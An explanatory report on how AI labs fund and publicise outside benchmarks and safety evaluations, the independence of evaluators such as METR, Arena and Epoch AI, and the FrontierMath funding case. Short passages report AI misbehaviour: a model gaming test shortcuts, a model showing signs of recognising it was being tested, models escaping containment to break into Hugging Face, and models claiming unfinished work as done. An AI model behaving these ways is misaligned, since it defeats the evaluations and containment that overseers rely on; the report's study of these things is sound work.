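# How AI labs use outside benchmarks in their publicity, and how far to trust the results

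## What is a third-party benchmark score, and who has a hand in it?

A third-party benchmark score shows how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model did on a test that someone other than the model's maker built or ran. AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which build the most capable general models, quote these scores when they announce new models. Customers use the scores to choose between products, and investors and regulators watch them too. Most of these readers cannot examine a model's abilities themselves, which is why *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls those abilities a credence good, the economists' term for a product whose quality the buyer has to take on trust. The organisations behind the tests often depend on the labs for money, access to models or publicity, and people in the field disagree about how much that dependence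 affects the scores.

### The basic terms

A model is a program that has learned from a large body of data how to answer requests with text, computer code or images. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which compares tests by developers with tests by outsiders, uses "model" for the program's own components apart from any use, and "system" for a model at work inside an application. People nearly always test a system of some kind, because a model cannot open a file or run code without software around it. That software, called the harness, sets the model's tools, its memory and how its requests are chained during a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also counts the prompts and the rules for retrying a failed step as part of the harness. The same model can get very different scores in two harnesses.

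A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. It might hold 300 programming problems, with one point for each program that works. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. Some tests don't produce a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 publications, separates benchmarks from qualitative methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving.

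Tests also differ in purpose. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a safety evaluation measures whether a model, or the protections around it, causes or prevents harm. The two can overlap: a test of hacking skill measures a capability, but a lab may treat a high score as a reason to make the public version refuse certain requests.

A benchmark loses much of its value if its questions or answers appear in the model's training data, or if the model finds them on the web during the test. Evaluators call this contamination. One defence is a holdout set, a group of questions or answers that the evaluator keeps from the labs so that somebody can check a score independently.

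Most scores reach the public through two documents. The launch post is the lab's announcement of a new model, and it usually includes a table comparing the model's scores with those of its rivals. The system card is a longer technical and safety document that the lab publishes with the model.

### One score in six steps

Suppose a lab called Northmoor launches a model, Northmoor 3, and its launch post reports a score of 71% on Timetable 500. The lab, the model and the benchmark are all invented. Timetable 500 is a set of 500 railway-scheduling problems maintained by a small nonprofit, the Junction Group, and the model solved 355 of them. Many people made decisions that affected this score before it reached the launch post, and Northmoor may have had a say in most of those decisions.

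The first decision is to commission the test. Junction may have raised money from a charitable foundation and written Timetable 500 without speaking to any lab. Or Northmoor may have approached Junction and offered to pay, in which case Northmoor can influence the subject, the deadline and the terms of the contract. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers every outside assessor compensation, in cash or in free use of its models, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result. Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements.

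Next, somebody writes the questions. A lab that paid for them may help choose the topics and difficulty, and its contract may give it a copy of the problems or even the answers. Evaluators can limit what the lab sees. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, keeps a holdout set that it shares with nobody outside. When it runs private questions for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary statistics, so that the developer cannot tell which tasks its model failed and train for them. Secrecy does not guarantee a better measure, though. In a simulated market of labs, customers and regulators, Dave and colleagues found that switching from public to private holdout benchmarks brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. The simulation is only a source of hypotheses, as they present it.

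The people who write a benchmark's questions may have no part in the rest of the testing. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report finding no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

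Junction now needs to use the model. Once Northmoor 3 is on sale, Junction can buy access like any customer. Before then, Northmoor decides which version Junction sees, for how long, and whether the safety filters are on. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send requests and read the replies but can't see the model's inner workings. Evaluators may also get little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four, NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

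Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run it. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed a test without controlling those resources never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which requires the ability to repeat a test and to keep testing over time. The distinction still fits Junction well, since it may have written every question in Timetable 500 and yet be unable to test Northmoor 3 before launch day unless Northmoor agrees.

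Then somebody runs the test. If the questions are public, Northmoor can run the test itself, and the 71% is then a third-party score only in the sense that outsiders wrote the problems. Many figures in launch posts are produced this way. If Junction runs the test, it picks the harness and decides how many attempts and how much computing time the model gets, but the lab may still advise. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on how to get the strongest performance from its models. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own software for letting a model work through long tasks. OpenAI argues that a bare harness can hide abilities that ordinary users will have access to. That is a fair point, but the approach also favours higher scores.

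Whoever runs a test also decides what counts as a success, and that decision can change the result greatly. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by using shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

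The next step is publication, which depends heavily on the contract between the developer and the tester. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. They allow the tester to publish research from the work for non-commercial purposes if OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing first. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. SecureBio's rules give the developer less control. The company sees the report in advance and may point out confidential business information, but it cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. A reader who sees only the 71% therefore cannot tell whether Northmoor had a veto over Junction's report, a right to see it early, or neither.

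The last step is publicising the score, and Northmoor alone controls its launch post. It can print the 71% in large type or leave it out, choose which rivals appear in the table, and mention or omit the harness. System cards work in a similar way. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it has the final say on what goes into them, though it shows evaluators the summaries it plans to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes cards that omit the test's methods or do not name the evaluator. Junction can publish its own account on its website, but far fewer people are likely to read it there.

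### How far the evaluator stands from the lab

Northmoor could call the score "third-party" in every version of this story, because the field uses the word loosely. OpenAI uses it for assessors it pays, whom the contract excerpts call "Supplier". The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of the large labs, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) uses the term for outsiders who check a developer's own tests, outsiders who bring their own methods, and outsiders who add capacity when the developer's staff are busy. NPR used it for Accenture, a consulting firm that promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses and whose evaluators are to work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's.

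*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after a request from the state's governor, uses a stricter division. The first party is the developer, a second party is a contractor it hires, and a third party is an outsider whose distinctive value lies in "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how to report flaws in AI systems, describes the same division as a spectrum from in-house to contracted to independent. By this division, the result is first-party if Northmoor's staff run Timetable 500 and second-party if Northmoor hires Junction to run it. A university group that buys access to the finished model and publishes without asking anyone is a third party.

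The strict definition is clear, but hard to apply to the cases that matter most. Hardly any test of an unreleased model could qualify, because a non-disclosure agreement is a contract. Outsiders who wait for the release also face restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that labs' terms of service often forbid safety research, and that researchers who break them risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

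It helps, then, to ask separately who did the work, who paid and who controlled the report. An outside evaluator is any organisation, other than the lab itself, that builds or runs a test of the lab's model, whoever pays for it. In a sponsored evaluation, the lab gives the evaluator money, computing credits or another benefit. In an independent evaluation, the lab neither pays the evaluator nor controls what it publishes. An evaluation can be neither sponsored nor independent, for example if Northmoor pays Junction nothing but keeps a veto over its report.

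These words describe a single evaluation better than they describe an organisation. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts nothing from others, so some of its evaluations are sponsored and others are not. NPR quoted METR's disclosure that it gets some of the computing power it uses on the labs' products for free, and otherwise takes no payment from them. Free computing counts as sponsorship here because METR itself lists the arrangement among the things that encourage it to stay on good terms with the labs, though this may seem harsh on an organisation that turns down fees.

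Adan and colleagues ask for more. They consider whether evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence, and also whether they have the means to rerun the test and the funding to continue. An evaluator can meet the narrower definition for one report and have no prospect of producing another.

### Who the outside evaluators are

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The best known fall into four kinds.

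Some outside evaluators are nonprofits that make benchmarks. Epoch AI makes FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. ARC Prize maintains the ARC-AGI series, puzzles that are easy for most people but have been difficult for models. Both are benchmark organisations, meaning outside evaluators whose main product is a public benchmark or leaderboard.

Companies also publish rankings. Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, shows a visitor two answers from unnamed models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a leaderboard. Its scores therefore measure what people prefer rather than the share of problems solved. Artificial Analysis combines results from several benchmarks into one index, and Vals AI focuses on professional work such as law and finance.

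Risk evaluators study whether a model could do serious harm. They usually produce a report on one model, often from tests before its release. METR looks at how much a model can do without human help, and Apollo Research looks for deception. In Apollo's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model was led to believe that high marks might block its release, and it still answered correctly. But Apollo's staff also read the model's reasoning, which a score alone doesn't show, and found clear signs that it suspected a test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, also works in this area, and its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group.

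Governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) designs and runs tests of capabilities that may pose risks. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also works on evaluation methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026. Neither body relies on fees from labs, but both need a lab's cooperation to see a model before release. The UK and the US belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, work on common methods of measurement, according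 to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network has published three joint tests so far, and in each of them the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models.

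## Why do labs and benchmark organisations work together?

Northmoor could have tested its model on railway problems it wrote itself and published the result, but few buyers would have trusted the score much. A lab knows far more about its model than any customer does, and it profits from a high score. An outsider's test is more credible because the outsider usually has less to gain from a flattering result. The lab gets a score that people will believe, and the outsider gets some mix of money, early access to models and attention.

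Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the buyer's difficulty into a formula. A model has a true quality, *q*, that the public cannot see. The public sees only a score, *s*:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

Here *ξ* is bias, for instance from questions leaking into the training data, and *ε* is random noise. *B* is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions still distinguish good models from one another. Halving *B* doubles the random part of the error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points when *B* is 1, the standard deviation rises to 8 points when *B* is 0.25, and a 5-point lead over a rival then means very little. A lab that wants people to believe its score therefore needs a good benchmark. But it also wants a high score, and *ξ* can raise the score without any improvement in the model.

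### Who the scores are for

Companies that buy AI are the most obvious audience for benchmark results, because they have to decide which model to trust and testing the candidates themselves is slow and expensive (The Next Web, 2026). Labs know this and advertise accordingly. In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro at a company event as ranked first on every LMArena leaderboard. The example comes from ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*, a summary of a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester, who argues that labs now stress popularity with voters over technical performance.

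A first place can depend on very few votes. Researchers at MIT and IBM Research found that removing two votes out of 57,477 could change the leader on one version of the Arena ranking, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. They had searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would hardly ever change the leader. Both models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so OpenAI would have led either way. But if the runner-up had belonged to a rival, those two votes would have decided which lab could advertise a first place.

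Investors, like customers, need a way to compare labs' models, and they have more money at stake. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the Arena's leaderboard scores. This was his impression of the market rather than a measurement. It is still plausible that labs want good scores to show investors, because the revenue and user numbers they can present before a share sale are weak evidence of whether their next model will be better than a competitor's.

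Regulators have become an audience more recently. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the American laws. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by an independent verification organisation, a body that the government licenses to check AI systems. CNBC (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters he had met one of the bill's sponsors to support this provision.

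Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed two California bills on the subject, which the governor signed in September. That support committed them to little, because the main bill lets evaluators apply for official approval but doesn't oblige any developer to hire one. OpenAI's support for the federal provision is harder to dismiss as a gesture, because that provision would bind OpenAI itself. Labs also have voters to think about. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if that slowed development.

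A lab needs an outsider's credibility most when something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then brought in two METR employees and a contractor to prepare a report on the incident. If it had published only its own account, readers would have had good reason to wonder what it had left out.

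Rival labs and potential recruits probably watch the rankings too. When Google claimed first place, it was also claiming to have beaten OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers choosing an employer cannot see a lab's unreleased work, so they may take a high rank as a sign of quality. Pay and reputation also affect their choice, which would make the effect of rankings hard to isolate.

### Scores as a development tool

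Labs also pay for evaluations because they want to improve their models. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* attributes demand for its paid service to labs' need for feedback they can act on. The service breaks down a model's performance by area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions over a long conversation. TBPN Digest's *lm arena raises 150m at 17b valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), an account of an interview with the company's chief executive, compares the service to a "full body scan". Customers can also see samples of the user feedback behind the results, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

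The feedback is also valuable in itself because it records what real people ask for and which answers they prefer. Arena (2026) says in its published policy that when it tests an unreleased model, it shares conversation data with the model's maker after removing personal information. Larger labs get more of this kind of data. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports a study's finding that models from OpenAI and Google had received 61.4% of it. The study also criticises LMArena for letting large labs test many versions of a model in private. LMArena disputes the study.

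Much of the money a lab pays a leaderboard company may buy information that any manufacturer would want about its product, so the payment isn't necessarily an attempt to buy a better position. But the lab can use the same information to make a model more useful or to make it better at winning votes, and someone looking at the leaderboard cannot easily tell which it has done.

### Why a lab pays for a test that its models fail

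A lab may pay for a benchmark that makes its current models look bad partly because many problems in an existing benchmark may not help to distinguish the leading models. Suppose that, in Timetable 500, every leading model solves the 300 easiest problems, some models solve some of the next 150, and no model solves the last 50. Northmoor 3's total of 355 would then include 55 of the middle group. A rival that solved 45 of them would score 69%, against Northmoor 3's 71%. The whole difference would come from those 150 problems, because both models would have the same results on the other 350.

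Esposito and Zhang describe the general pattern with a second formula. The power of a question to separate models is

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where *θ* is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function *φ* is highest when the two are equal and falls away on both sides, so a question that is far too hard is as useless as one that is far too easy. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a question leaks or as labs train for it. When models improve, *c* goes up, the middle 150 problems become easy, and the last 50 start to matter. If nobody adds harder ones, the benchmark eventually stops measuring anything. This can happen fast. Models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within eighteen months of its introduction.

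A lab that pays for very hard questions gets a test that will be informative in a year or two. It also has more room to show progress, because a model that scores 2% can gain 98 points, while one that scores 71% can gain at most 29. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, on which its o3 model scored 25.3% when other models had not passed 2%. A hard test gives the lab's researchers a target too, since it is easier to organise a large team around raising a number than around making a model "better at mathematics".

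The lab can also try its unreleased models on similar problems, so it may know that a test is within its reach even though every model on the market fails it. Commissioning a hard test is then less risky than it looks, although a rival could still pass it first.

A less strategic reason is that good hard questions are expensive and few others will pay for them. Esposito and Zhang studied data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI, on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. After allowing for field, credentials and experience, the premium over usual hourly pay was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter. Micro1 sells this labour and has an interest in showing that it is scarce, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, it makes sense that someone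 who can write a problem the best models can't solve can charge for it.

The maker of a public benchmark cannot charge most of the people who benefit, because hospitals, regulators and competing labs can all use the scores for free. In a simple model, a benchmark maker captures only a fraction, *α*, of the value it creates, and it stops investing when its share of the benefit from another dollar falls below a dollar. If *α* is 0.2, it stops when another dollar would still bring society five dollars of benefit. A lab can capture more of the value than a university or a charity could, because a good score helps it sell its product, so it has more reason to fund hard tests.

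Labs also have a reason to influence the benchmarks they fund. Esposito and Zhang add a term to their model for the effort a company makes to shift a benchmark towards its own strengths. In the model, the return on this effort rises with the stakes attached to the score and with the designers' openness to influence. A company can benefit if the benchmark covers subjects in which its AI models do well and leaves out those in which they do badly, without anyone changing a mark. These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions. The paper's wage data support the part about costly experts, but do not show how often labs try to influence benchmarks.

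### What evaluators get besides money

An evaluator that cannot test the newest models will soon lose its audience. This is especially true of Arena, which needs current models to offer its visitors. Arena's *$100M in eight months*, a letter from its chief executive, reports more than 10 million monthly visitors and 82 million votes in total. Some visitors presumably come because the site lets individuals try the leading models for free. If a lab supplied no models, Arena would have fewer visitors and votes, and therefore less analysis to sell.

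Evaluators benefit more from access to a model before its release than after. Most press coverage appears around the launch, and evaluators can be part of it only if they have already finished their tests. Early access also lets risk evaluators warn about a dangerous model before it is on sale, when a warning is much more useful.

Labs also give benchmark organisations computing credits, as they have METR, and advice on running the tests. Attention can bring money from elsewhere. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The announcement came before the Hugging Face report raised METR's profile further, but METR was already known for its task-length estimates, which depend on access to each new model.

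### How evaluators pay their way

Arena, which ranks AI models, now sells evaluations to the labs that make them. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, funded by grants and donations. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*, a Turkish newspaper report, these came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Together AI and Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google. Google was therefore helping to fund a ranking of its own models before Arena offered any paid service. When the project became a company in 2025, LMArena said that it had not fully worked out a business model but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. LMArena's *New Product* introduced AI Evaluations, a commercial service for labs, developers and other businesses, which started in September 2025.

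LMArena's sales grew quickly. LMArena (2026) announced in January that its "annualized consumption run rate" had passed $30 million in December. A run rate scales sales over a short period up to a full year, so this means roughly $2.5 million a month. The company also announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In June 2026 the run rate reached $100 million. In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*.

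Both run rates come from Arena. It called the first "consumption" and the second "revenue", so they may not measure exactly the same thing. Neither announcement gives the share that labs pay, rather than other businesses. But LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations, and all three have models on its leaderboard.

According to TBPN Digest, Arena argues that selling a rank would not be worth even hundreds of millions of dollars, because customers pay for a neutral judge and would leave if they stopped trusting it. This is a good argument against an outright sale, which would be hard to keep secret, but it is less convincing for small favours that customers would struggle to notice, such as extra private tests or a new category in which a big client happens to do well. Arena has also begun to rank models on their conduct, for example whether they claim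 to have finished work they have not done. Several OpenAI models came near the top of the preliminary table, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. That order may well be right, but Arena now judges the safety of its customers' models as well as their skill.

Design Arena, a separate company from Arena, also sells to labs, which pay it for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmarking on launch day. It launched in July 2025, and Sacra's analyst profile, *Design Arena*, estimates that its annualised revenue was about $60 million a year later. This outside estimate is less reliable than a company's accounts. Most of the money comes from a small number of customers, so losing one would hurt the company.

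Vals AI, which tests AI models, raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year, CNBC reported. The funding could keep it running without revenue for a while, but investors expect a return, and AI labs are among its most likely customers.

The nonprofits rely more on donors. METR said that it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face report. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says that 6% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from employees of OpenAI and 32% from employees of Anthropic, all as donations without conditions. Transluce received nothing from the labs themselves and, as of November 2026, had never carried out a paid evaluation, though the policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses the payment.

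Together the two groups of employees supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue, which is a lot for an organisation that evaluates their employers' models. Employees may give because they worry about what their lab is doing, so their donations aren't the same as payments from the lab. But employees who hold shares also gain if the lab does well. The figure may also leave out some relevant donations, because Transluce counts people as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave. It would not include a donation from someone who had left with valuable shares. Disclosure on this scale is useful, and it would be unfair if Transluce looked worse than organisations that publish less.

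Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards from inside Anthropic. It said it is funding the work directly because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It is also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that plan to try out parts of the same arrangement with their own funds.

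### Shared donors and former colleagues

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that evaluators who refuse payment from labs can still be too close to them. He was responding to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, said that labs should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman asked whether the Forum's own members would qualify.

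Part of Bak-Coleman's evidence is that people move between the labs, the charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, was once a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. He also worked at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and at a Georgetown University centre that received money from the same circle of donors. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman says such careers are common among the Forum's members.

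His other evidence concerns donors. Many of these organisations have received money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to decide how to do the most good and that has spent heavily on risks from AI. Bak-Coleman says some of the charities' billionaire backers have also invested in AI companies. The evaluators' money therefore comes, through nonprofits, from people who may profit if the labs succeed. He asks how readers would feel about an oil industry whose investors funded the charities that funded its environmental inspectors.

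Bak-Coleman takes his standard from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks its staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. METR applies this test to the people working on a particular assessment, but Bak-Coleman applies it to whole organisations and their donors, which makes it much harder to pass. He expects people to object that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former lab employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. He replies that he is criticising the structure rather than anybody's intentions, and that the public has to be able to see the evaluators as independent.

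Bak-Coleman's map of connections shows who worked where and who gave money to whom, but it doesn't show that any evaluator softened a report. He says that the map is incomplete, that he made it with a lot of help from AI, and that not every member of the Forum fits the pattern. Donors' influence could also make evaluators too harsh on the labs, since donors who fear that AI is dangerous might welcome alarming findings, whatever shares they own. Bak-Coleman himself is sceptical of such fears and calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank". Either way, a shared outlook could affect which questions evaluators ask, and no rule about fees would prevent that.

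In a small field some overlap is hard to avoid, because many of the people who know how to test an advanced model learned to do it at a lab or at another evaluator. Under a policy last updated a few weeks before the essay, Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and it discloses relevant funding alongside its findings. These steps address conflicts that a person or a grant creates, but not the broader complaint that the same few donors support much of the field.

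### What each side could lose

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the question for an auditor after an unfavourable report is "Is my business going to dry up?" A company such as Design Arena, with a few large customers, could lose revenue, while METR mostly risks losing access to models. A lab that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less time with the next model, or invite someone else, without cancelling a contract or complaining in public. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes licensed verification organisations, fears that evaluators who depend on labs for revenue will start "rubber-stamping" to stay in favour.

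Kalkar and colleagues conclude that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Informal contact between evaluators and lab staff can also be risky. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on informal help from lab staff now have reason to expect less of it.

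Labs also have something to lose if they fall out with a respected evaluator, because they would have to explain why and their next scores would look less convincing. They have had more to lose since September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. If METR refused to take part, or left and gave its reasons, the promise would look empty. An evaluator with its own money can more easily refuse or leave, so METR's $71 million strengthens its position as well as paying its staff. It could also keep testing the versions that labs sell to the public, unless the labs closed its accounts.

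The balance of power depends on the lab and the evaluator. If OpenAI withdrew its models from Arena, the ranking would lose some of its best-known entries and Arena might lose a large customer. OpenAI would disappear from a table that millions of people consult, and some of them would assume that its models could no longer compete. Both organisations therefore have good reason to avoid a quarrel. A new lab with one little-known model has no comparable influence, because Arena could drop it without most visitors noticing.

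## What happened when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath?

OpenAI's purchase of FrontierMath is the best-known case of a lab paying for a benchmark and then advertising its score on it. Epoch AI, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, has since published the main terms of the deal and several checks on whether OpenAI's access to the answers helped its models. This evidence supports the complaints about secrecy much more strongly than it supports the suspicion of cheating.

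### A benchmark with no named sponsor

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The benchmark was a collection of new problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A researcher in the right branch of mathematics would typically need several hours to solve one, and several days for the hardest. Each has an exact answer, often a whole number, which a program can check. The problems had not been published, so contamination was unlikely, and this was a large part of the benchmark's appeal.

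On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model it had not yet released. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's chart showed o3 scoring 25.2% on FrontierMath and the previous best model scoring 2.0%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said during the livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to an article carried by BusinessGhana in April 2025. This means OpenAI had let the model use a very large amount of computing on each problem.

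The same day, Epoch added a footnote to its FrontierMath paper, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not say in the footnote that the support included money, or that OpenAI had many of the questions and answers.

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained about this on LessWrong, an online forum about AI risk. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements to keep the problems from leaking, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. According to the post, they had not heard about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. If they had known, some might have refused to help a lab measure its progress, and others might have expected higher pay from a wealthy company than from a nonprofit.

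Outside critics worried more about the score. In *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of the labs' claims, who thought the o3 presentation made OpenAI look closer to human-level AI than it was. Marcus wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its model on the problems, directly or indirectly.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to be open with the mathematicians.

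### The terms of the contract

Epoch AI gave a fuller account soon afterwards in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and answers, except for a holdout set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores. It could not share the problems with anyone else unless OpenAI agreed in writing, and it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship. Epoch had asked for that permission before the November release and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

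These terms gave OpenAI two advantages over its rivals, even without any misuse of the answers. It could test unreleased models on FrontierMath whenever it liked, while Google and Anthropic had to rely on Epoch to run theirs. It also controlled when the public learned of its role, and allowed disclosure only when it had a record score to announce. OpenAI may have had a commercial reason for the delay, since companies often keep their suppliers confidential. But for about six weeks, FrontierMath appeared to be independent of the AI labs.

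Epoch also changed its explanation for not telling all the contributors about the funding. Besiroglu at first blamed the contract, though he added that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that a lab was paying. Epoch later said the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two statements are consistent if the contract only barred Epoch from naming OpenAI. But in that case Epoch was to blame for much of what the contributors didn't know, because it could have told all of them what it told some.

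The holdout set was also less complete than Besiroglu's first statement suggested. He described a set, unseen by OpenAI, that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at the time that Epoch was still developing it. According to the fuller account, the set was unfinished, and OpenAI would own these problems too and see the questions. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. No outsider had therefore confirmed the 25.2% when OpenAI showed its chart in December.

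### Why the released o3 scored about 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch published its own result on 18 April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. In Epoch's test, the model solved about 10% of the problems. On its methods and results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI says that it took no part in OpenAI's tests and suggests why the two results differed. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more compute, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used a later set of 290.

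The change of problems is unlikely to account for the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set of 290 problems included all 180 earlier ones, and o3 had solved the same 45 and none of the new ones, it would have scored about 16%. Epoch gave a margin of error of 2 points for another model that scored 10% on the later set, so chance alone would not easily explain the rest of the gap.

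ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December preview and had been tuned for chat and other products. ARC Prize had tested both on ARC-AGI-1, its visual puzzles. The preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted, while the released model scored 53% at its medium setting and often failed to return answers at its highest. Part of that drop may reflect training, because OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and it didn't directly train the released model on those puzzles.

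The best evidence for the effect of computing power comes from OpenAI's own launch figures. Glazer pointed out that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's April result for o3 matched the lower December score. The preview model's scores had therefore already differed by a similarly large amount between two test set-ups, months before OpenAI released a different version.

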